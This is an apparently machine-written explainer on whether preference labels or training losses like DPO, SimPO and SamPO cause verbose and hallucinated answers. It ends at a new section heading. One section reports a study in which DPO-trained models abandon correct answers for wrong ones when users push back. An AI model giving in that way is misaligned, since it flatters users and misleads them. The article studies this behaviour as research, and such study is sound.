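# Better preference data or modified objectives: which reduces verbosity and hallucination more in language models?

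## What are the two kinds of remedy, and how is success measured?

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then usually learns to imitate good example answers. In preference training, people or a judge model compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the model learns from these choices. Comparisons are easier to collect than example answers, and they capture qualities that are hard to write down as rules. But preference training has two well-known side effects. Models tend to write more than the question needs, and the training can reinforce confident false statements.

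Researchers have tried to reduce verbosity and hallucination in two ways. Some correct the preference comparisons a model is trained on, while others keep the comparisons and change the training objective. The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp, and finding it requires looking at the formulas.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses. A labeller has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt is usually written $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "loser").

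Most methods assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and the chance that a labeller prefers one response depends on the difference between the scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people's preferences are sometimes circular, which no single score can reproduce. For verbosity and hallucination, it matters more that the reward reflects whatever influenced the labellers, so if they lean towards long answers, length becomes part of the reward.

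The older way to use the pairs has two steps. Developers first train a reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. Training minimizes its loss, the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

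Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized reinforcement-learning problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

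$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

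with $\hat r_l$ built the same way from the rejected response $y_l$.

- The mean runs over all preference pairs in the training set.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method resists moving away from the reference model.
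- $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two responses: $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability. An implicit reward is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was at the start.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the loss weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, so the pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly count most.

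This loss has no term for whether an answer is true or how long it needs to be, so both affect training only through the texts and the preference label.

### How one label can reward both faults

In an invented example, a labeller compares two responses to the prompt "When did the Suez Canal open?" One response is "1869." The other is "The Suez Canal opened in 1859. Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project, and the new waterway spared ships the long voyage around Africa and transformed trade between Europe and Asia." The long response is wrong, because 1859 is the year digging began. A hurried labeller who does not check the date may well choose it.

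That label is a single bit, so it does not record whether the labeller liked the detail, the fluent tone or the date. DPO then raises the probability of the whole text, including the wrong year. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two answers about the capital of Australia, an elaborate one naming Sydney and the single word "Canberra".

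Length is a spurious feature in such data, meaning that it predicts the labels without making a response better. Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality explains. Its symptom in the finished model is verbosity, which is length that adds nothing useful, so word count alone does not measure it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark that sets a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt and counts the characters a model writes beyond it. The minimum for the Suez question is four digits, while an explanation of how the canal changed world trade may take a paragraph without being verbose.

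A hallucination is a false statement or, in image description, one that the image does not support. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, combine many earlier definitions into one, an inaccurate model of some reference world that becomes visible to the user. This definition is useful because it requires a test to name its reference, such as a knowledge base, a source document or a picture. Hallucinations can be short. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes a model that gave three different wrong birthdays for the same person, in day-month form, even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

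### Sorting the remedies

A data-side remedy changes which preference pairs the model trains on, or how those pairs are written or labelled, without changing the loss. An algorithmic remedy uses the same pairs but changes the loss, the reward model's structure or the reward formula.

| Remedy | What it does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Has a more careful judge decide again which response is better | Data-side |
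| Balancing | Selects pairs so that longer responses win about as often as shorter ones | Data-side |
| Rewriting | Trims or corrects the text of a response | Data-side |
| Adding pairs | Supplies comparisons that the dataset lacked | Data-side |
| Length penalty | Subtracts an amount from the reward that grows with length | Algorithmic |
| Length normalization | Divides a response's log probability by its length | Algorithmic |
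| Margin | Demands that the chosen response win by a set amount | Algorithmic |
| Split reward model | Learns quality and length in separate parts, then drops the length part | Algorithmic |

Ties and on-policy data are two kinds of response pairs that can be added to the preference data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature and are labeled at random. With enough ties in the data, training no longer favors that feature. On-policy data consists of pairs whose responses the model in training wrote itself or could readily have written, so the comparisons cover mistakes it actually makes.

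Simple preference optimization (SimPO) is a good specimen of the algorithmic side. Its loss, which Raheja and Pochhi set beside DPO's, has the same outer shape but a different score for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l - \gamma)\big], \qquad s_w = \beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $s_l$ is the same score for the rejected response, $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen one and $\gamma$ is the margin. The division turns a sum over words into an average per word, so extra words no longer add to the score simply by being there. That helps if the loss itself produces excess length; whether it does, or whether the labels are to blame, is a separate question. SimPO also drops the reference model. It thus differs from DPO in three ways at once, and a plain contest between the two cannot show which of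 the three shortened the answers.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods differently, into data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. Its data category includes a method that minimizes the loss for the worst-off group of annotators. That method is algorithmic by the definition above because it changes the objective, even though it addresses a problem in the data.

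Some remedies could fit either category. Reweighting, which multiplies each pair's contribution to the loss by some factor, counts as algorithmic because it changes only how strongly each pair affects training, not the pairs themselves or the direction of any preference. It could also be called a change to the data, since a factor of two has the same effect as storing the pair twice. A method that only sets some weights to zero counts as data-side because it is a filter.

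Inverting preference labels is a data-side remedy, even when it happens inside the loss and the stored file never changes. Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the DPO formula gives exactly the same gradient as relabelling the pair in the file.

A margin that depends on new annotations is the hardest case to classify. Chaduvula and colleagues label every response as factual or hallucinated, swap the pairs in which the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, and then subtract a constant $\lambda$ inside the loss wherever a factual response is preferred to a hallucinated one. The swap is a data-side remedy, while the margin is a mixed one because it changes the loss using information that the original pairs did not contain. Its success would show that factuality labels combined with a new loss help, but not that a new loss can replace better labels. Measuring how much each part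 contributes requires testing them separately.

### Measuring length and quality

Answer length, counted in words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that models process), is the easiest measure to compute, but it is ambiguous because it falls both when a model stops padding and when it leaves out information the user needed. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separated length from information using GPT-4's answers. When they pasted three copies of an answer together, adding length but no information, a judge preferred the result to the ordinary answer less than half the time. When they requested detailed answers, the judge preferred those to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. Much of the preference for longer answers is a preference for their content, so a remedy that cuts both length and content is not clearly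 an improvement.

Most experiments therefore pair length with a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline model's. The best-known version, AlpacaEval, uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. It was easy to game by making answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one.

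Their correction is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$p(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\big(\Delta\text{len}/\text{sd}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta\text{len}$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\text{sd}$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference counts little more than a large one. The other terms capture how good the model is overall and how well it does on instructions of varying difficulty. The corrected score is the win rate recomputed with the length term set to zero, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long.

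The correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the model ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But for an older GPT-4 version, the gap between concise and verbose prompting fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, so a rise of a few points in this measure can still partly reflect style. Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths directly, comparing each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range.

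Length can also change how models rank on tests graded with a checklist, since a longer answer has more chances to meet an item on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists five models' scores on HealthBench, one such test of medical answers, after a deduction of 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, fell from the highest raw score of the five, 64.2, to the lowest score after the deduction, 50.9.

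None of these adjustments checks facts. If a confident error fools the judge, it still counts as a win at equal length.

### Measuring false statements

Tests of truthfulness measure either the share of claims that are true or the share of responses that are hallucinated. *FActScore* (2023) measures the first. It splits a response into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. The second measure, the response-level hallucination rate, is defined differently across papers, so their rates are rarely comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts any response with at least one error, whereas Chaduvula and colleagues count responses that a judge scores below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

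Length also affects the two units differently. If each claim a model makes is independently true with probability 0.9, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^n$.

| | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 65% | 88% |
| Share of true claims | 90% | 90% |
| Expected true claims | 9 | 18 |
| Expected false claims | 1 | 2 |

Halving the answer's length lowers the response-level rate by 23 points, but it removes nine true claims and doesn't make any remaining claim more reliable. To get the same drop at full length, the model would have to raise its per-claim accuracy from 90% to about 95%, roughly halving its errors.

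In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on biographies written by GPT-4o. Errors within a biography were nearly independent, with a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. Errors may still cluster in biographies of obscure people, in which case fewer responses contain an error than the formula predicts. The assumption of constant accuracy held less well, as the share of true claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, chiefly because the model stated its most reliable facts first and less reliable details later. A shorter answer can therefore also raise the share of true claims a little, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

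OpenAI's figures show that accuracy per claim and accuracy per response can improve by different amounts, and either can improve more. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models, the share of incorrect claims was 12.9% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for gpt-5-main, about a quarter lower. The share of responses with a major error fell by more, from 20.6% to 11.6%, while the number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update accordingly gives both rates, since a reader with only one cannot tell whether a model is more accurate or just terser.

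*FActScore* measures precision but not recall, so a model that declines difficult questions or offers fewer facts can score higher.

For models that describe images, the usual measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). It compares the objects mentioned in a caption with human annotations of the image. CHAIR$_i$ is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR$_s$ is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. One caption in the paper mentions a woman, a cell phone and a bench, but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects is absent, so CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33 and CHAIR$_s$ is 1 for that caption. The original version covers 80 kinds of object and does not count false colours, numbers or actions.

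Like the response-level rate, CHAIR$_s$ can improve simply because the model describes less of the picture, so it needs to be read alongside caption length. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a method that lowered CHAIR also cut captions from 61.1 words to 29.6, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 0.78 to 0.70. With both models capped at 64 tokens, CHAIR$_s$ still fell from 0.280 to 0.215, so brevity does not obviously explain all of the gain, although the treated model's captions were still shorter under the cap. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November 2026) still relies on CHAIR but also reports that caption length stayed close to the untreated model's.

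## Does excess length come from the labels or from the loss?

The chosen responses in preference datasets are often only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet models trained on them can write much longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO on either dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as the responses it had learned from.

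Excess length has two common explanations. The labels may favor longer answers, in which case any method that learns from them well will lengthen answers. Or DPO's loss may treat long and short responses unequally, so that even fair labels produce long answers. Collecting better labels will not help much if the loss is the cause. If the labels are the cause, a new loss has to counteract the preference for length in its training data.

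### The case for the labels

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what DPO learns from skewed labels in a simplified log-linear model. The model describes each response by features $\phi(x,y)$, here quality and length, and gives it a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. The difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of training and $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. This makes DPO a logistic regression that predicts the winner of each pair from the differences in features.

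Training settles where the average gradient is zero. The gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi\big]$$

When the reward differences are small, $1-\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 as long as $z$ lies between −1 and 1. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\tilde\theta, \qquad\text{so at the optimum}\qquad \Sigma\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

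- $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$. Its length entry is how much longer the chosen responses are than the rejected ones, on average.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, the products of the differences. Its off-diagonal entry is positive when the better response in a pair is usually also the longer one.

Only $\mu$ depends on the labels. Swapping chosen and rejected reverses the sign of every difference in a pair, which does not change the products in $\Sigma$.

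If both features have differences with a mean square of 1, and $\rho$ is the off-diagonal entry, the two equations give a simple expression for the length weight:

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{length}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{length}} - \rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}}{1-\rho^2}$$

Moya and colleagues proved the general version of this. A spurious feature almost always gains some weight, positive or negative, if its mean difference is not zero or if it correlates with quality. With two features, length bias (a positive weight on length) arises when the chosen responses are longer than their quality predicts.

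This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the correlation. Here $\rho = 0.5$, so better responses tend to be longer, and the quality difference stays fixed at 0.04. The weights are in units of $2/\beta$.

| Mean quality difference | Mean length difference | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.053 | −0.027 |

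With a length difference of 0.04, the model learns to weight length as much as quality. With a difference of 0.02, the chosen responses are still longer on average, but the length weight is zero because their quality accounts for all of the extra length.

Moya and colleagues treat an exact zero as a rare coincidence. That is right for arbitrary data, but labellers who judge quality alone produce one. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 0.08 on quality and none on length, the same approximation gives $\mu = \tfrac12\Sigma\,(0.08,\,0) = (0.04,\,0.02)$. The second entry is positive even though length has no weight, so longer chosen responses are not by themselves evidence of biased labels. Testing for bias means checking whether they are longer than their quality would explain, which requires a measure of quality other than the labels.

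In the last row, the data is balanced so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. The model learns a length penalty from this data, even though the balancing looks fair. Better responses in these pairs are usually longer, so if the chosen responses are better but have the same average length as the rejected ones, the regression can fit the labels only by counting length against a response. The model would then prefer the shorter of two equally good answers.

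The size of this effect depends on how the balancing works. The calculation assumes that $\rho$ stays at 0.5, but discarding pairs in which the longer response won would also lower $\rho$. Matching the lengths within every pair removes all differences in length, so the pairs contain no evidence for or against longer responses.

Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help. The optimum does not depend on sample size, so a larger dataset only brings the model closer to the same wrong weight. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which more pairs do not reduce. The shift term does harm only when the relation between the spurious feature and quality changes after training.

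They tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels, where price, distance and rating determined quality and attributes such as lobby size were only correlated with it. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on data like its training data. Accuracy fell to 74% when these attributes no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. Their remedy changes the data by adding ties.

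All the experiments used constructed data, and the exact formula holds only while reward differences remain small, as they do early in training. A real language model also has no separate parameters for quality and length. The formula is better at predicting the direction of a data skew's effect than the size of that effect.

#### Length bias without a biased judge

A preference for length can enter the labels even if nobody prefers long answers. Some developers save the cost of a judge by having a large model write every chosen response and a small model every rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that any difference in habits between the two writers then predicts the label. If a share $p_c$ of the large model's responses has some property, and a share $p_r$ of the small model's, a guess based on that property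 alone finds the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, guessing from bullet points which response the large model wrote is right 75% of the time, regardless of the number of pairs. When many models write the responses and a judge picks the winner, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so bullet points predict the winner much less well.

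If the large model usually writes more than the small one, extra length also predicts the label, whether or not it makes a response better. Using responses from many models weakens this signal but may not remove it, because stronger models may write longer answers on average.

Curci and colleagues trained models on both kinds of data with a version of DPO that divides each implicit reward by the response's length. This should have removed much of the advantage of long responses, but models still learned less from the single-pair data. One small model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on a dataset with many writers and a judge. It lost an average of 0.1 points across several datasets that each came from a single pair of writers. The length correction didn't remove the writers' other habits, which models could still use as shortcuts.

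### The case for the loss

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_w = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}$$

Here $T_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response, $y_w^t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_w^{<t}$ is all the tokens before that one. The same change per token therefore adds up to a larger reward in a longer response.

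Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this sum makes DPO verbose because it overstates the reward of long chosen responses and understates that of short ones. In their view, the model therefore learns from long, plausible answers and largely ignores short, sound ones.

The direction of the distortion is less certain than this suggests. Suppose that the chosen response's log ratio is 0.02 per token higher than the rejected response's, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The difference between the two implicit rewards, $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$, is then as follows:

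| Log ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Chosen has 300 tokens, rejected 100 | Chosen has 100 tokens, rejected 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.01 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | 0 | 0.8 |

DPO computes a response's reward by summing the log-probability ratios of its tokens. If training has made both responses more probable than they were under the reference model, this sum inflates the reward difference when the chosen response is long, as Lu and colleagues argued. If both have become less probable, the difference is inflated when the chosen response is short. Either can happen under DPO because its loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

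A larger reward difference also does not give a pair more influence on training, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Pairs with a difference of 0.8 get a weight of 0.31, while those with a difference of 0 get 0.5. However, a long chosen response contributes more tokens to the gradient. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero and all pairs have equal weight, so only the number of tokens matters. If the sum does favour long responses, the argument is strongest at this point.

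The token sum follows correctly from the derivation of DPO. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, minimizing the loss recovers whatever reward the labels reflect, so if that reward ignores length, the model's reward does too. The sum can only affect which pairs move a real model furthest before training ends, but this matters because real training runs are short.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offered a different argument for blaming the loss. They compared how steeply the loss changes with the probability of each response and found that the ratio is

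$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

A longer response usually has a much lower probability, so the loss has a much steeper gradient with respect to that probability. If the longer response is chosen, DPO raises its probability. If it is rejected, DPO lowers its probability but doesn't necessarily make the shorter, chosen response more likely, so the net effect is longer responses.

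This argument is weak because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. A parameter's effect on a response's probability is proportional to that probability, since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. This factor exactly cancels the steepness, leaving only the gradient of the log-probability, which is a sum over tokens.

#### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

To remove the effect of the sum, Lu and colleagues proposed SamPO, which compares the same number of tokens from each response. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, SamPO draws 100 tokens at random from the chosen response and uses all 100 from the rejected one:

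$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}\Big)\Big]$$

$S_w$ and $S_l$ are random sets of token positions, each containing as many positions as the shorter response has tokens. With this sampling, each of the four entries in the table of reward differences above would be 0.2 on average. Dividing by length would also equalize the comparison, but Lu and colleagues preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens.

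They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs with AI-generated ratings. They took from it two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They then trained Tulu2-13B, an open model with no prior preference training, on each subset and on the full set. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and the individual score on one of them, IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

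| Training pairs | DPO, average | SamPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 | 37.89 | 38.01 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 | 6.00 | 33.93 |
| All | 51.97 | 52.81 | 43.76 | 44.12 |

The model averaged 49.69 before this training, so DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses lowered its average substantially, and SamPO on the same pairs avoided that drop. Each row holds the labels fixed and changes only the loss, so the 9-point difference must come from the loss. In the other two rows, changing the loss made a difference of less than a point.

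These figures measure accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about verbosity. IFEval accounts for about 60% of the gap between the two subsets under DPO, and its instructions include writing more than 400 words. A model that had learned to be extremely brief would fail many of them. This suggests that the model trained with DPO had learned to strongly favor short answers from data in which the shorter answer was always the preferred one.

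That would fit the case for the labels equally well. In this subset the mean length difference is strongly negative, and the log-linear formula predicts a penalty on length. The misleading skew came from the labels, and DPO's token sum let the model learn it much more thoroughly than SamPO did. The experiment shows that the loss can amplify a skew in the labels, but showing that the loss produces length by itself would require pairs with no skew.

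Lu and colleagues reported answer lengths for the full dataset. DPO raised Tulu2-13B's average answer length from 262 tokens to 372, while SamPO raised it to 339. Equalizing the token counts therefore removed 30% of the increase in that comparison, and the rest had some other cause.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

Neither account explains the doubling that Park and colleagues saw. In the dialogue data, the chosen responses were 3.9 tokens longer than the rejected ones. If the lengths of the two responses in a pair vary independently, 3.9 tokens is about 0.04 of the typical length difference within a pair, roughly the skew in the first row of the worked example. A skew that small can give length a positive weight, but simply imitating the chosen responses would have made answers only about 5% longer than the rejected ones.

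Answers also lengthened early in training, nearly doubling within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data when $\beta$ was 0.1. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, made answers even longer.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the training data, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variation on answers that the trained model wrote. They concluded that the reward is reasonable for texts like those in the data but extrapolates badly to the longer texts that the model starts to produce. Researchers knew this problem from separate reward models but had not expected it in DPO, which never scores new text during training.

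Some of that correlation would appear even if the model had learned nothing about length. When a model writes an answer, it gives the tokens it picks a higher log probability, on average, than the reference model does. The expected log ratio at each step is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it cannot be negative. A longer answer adds up more of these steps, so its implicit reward tends to be higher. The 30–46% therefore overstates how strongly the model has learned to favor length, although the doubling is a direct count of tokens and still needs an explanation.

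The labels and the loss both contribute to excess length when the model extrapolates. A slight skew towards longer answers in the data starts the increase, and once the model's answers are longer than any in the dataset, there are no preference pairs that could correct them.

### A bias that no single pair shows

The strongest evidence that labels can carry a bias through almost any loss concerns sycophancy, not length. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models a thousand factual questions that the models answered correctly, then objected to the answers, for example with "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training stages, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

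About half of the model's preference pairs came from the single-pair recipe, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate at which the trained model gave in to 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels but kept the same texts and loss, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level before training.

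Yet hardly any of the pairs show a model giving in to the user. Only 4% of the dataset is multi-turn conversations. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the visible examples should discourage sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs (of about 260,000) that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not lower its rate.

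The choice of writers for the responses predicted how sycophantic the trained models were. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the models' sycophancy.

Replacing DPO with six other preference losses made little difference. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, including SimPO, which averages over tokens and so avoids DPO's length problem. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half the increase. The model seems to pick up sycophancy from the contrast between two writers, which DPO and all six alternatives use.

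A bias toward length is easier to detect, since anyone can count the words in a pair. But the result suggests that a better loss does not remove the need for careful data, and that inspecting pairs one by one will not find every bias. This evidence comes from models with 7–8 billion parameters and a single kind of test, so it may not hold for larger models or other traits.

### How far the causes can be separated

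*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models each annotator as judging a response by its reward plus a personal bias towards some attribute, such as length. In this model, adding a constant to the reward of every long response and subtracting the same constant from every annotator's length bias leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The labels can therefore show which annotators favour length more than others do, but not whether the preference they all share is a bias or a correct judgement that longer answers are better.

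Experiments can help separate the two causes by comparing two attributes under the same labels and the same loss. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with the votes of 227 human annotators. Responses at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative won about 73% of the time, and responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, beat those without it at about the same rate. If the labels alone determined the result, DPO should have reinforced length and formatting to a similar degree.

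A model with 0.5 billion parameters went from 289 tokens per answer to 385, while its use of Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, a change within the noise. Token counts and percentages are hard to compare, so Ferrara and colleagues also took length and Markdown use separately and measured how much better the implicit reward predicted the annotators' votes when two responses differed in that attribute than when they did not. The gap was 0.126 for length and 0.066 for Markdown. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gaps were closer, at 0.095 and 0.067. Training seems to amplify length more than formatting.

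The token sum may contribute to verbosity in some models and datasets, but it does not explain it reliably. In the same study, SamPO, which removes the sum's dependence on length, gave longer answers than DPO in the smaller model (421 tokens against 385) and answers of about the same length in the larger one (383 against 378). Lu and colleagues had found that SamPO gave shorter answers than DPO on Tulu2-13B.

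The starting model also affects how much answers lengthen. Lu and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback made Tulu2-13B's answers 42% longer but barely changed Llama3-8B-Instruct's, which went from 421 to 422 tokens. They suggested that the Llama model was stable because it had already been through extensive preference training.

The evidence favors the labels over the loss as the source of the direction in which a model's behavior shifts. Reversing the labels reversed the effect on sycophancy, and pairs in which the shorter response always won appear to have made a model too brief. The loss, the value of $\beta$ and the starting model affect how far a model moves in that direction. These influences multiply rather than add, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the excess length to the labels and the rest to the loss. A cleaner answer would require training on several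 sets of labels with several losses and measuring answer length each time. Lu and colleagues varied both but reported only accuracy for the subsets, and Ferrara and colleagues measured length but used a single set of human labels.

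## How much does a new objective shorten answers when the data stay the same?

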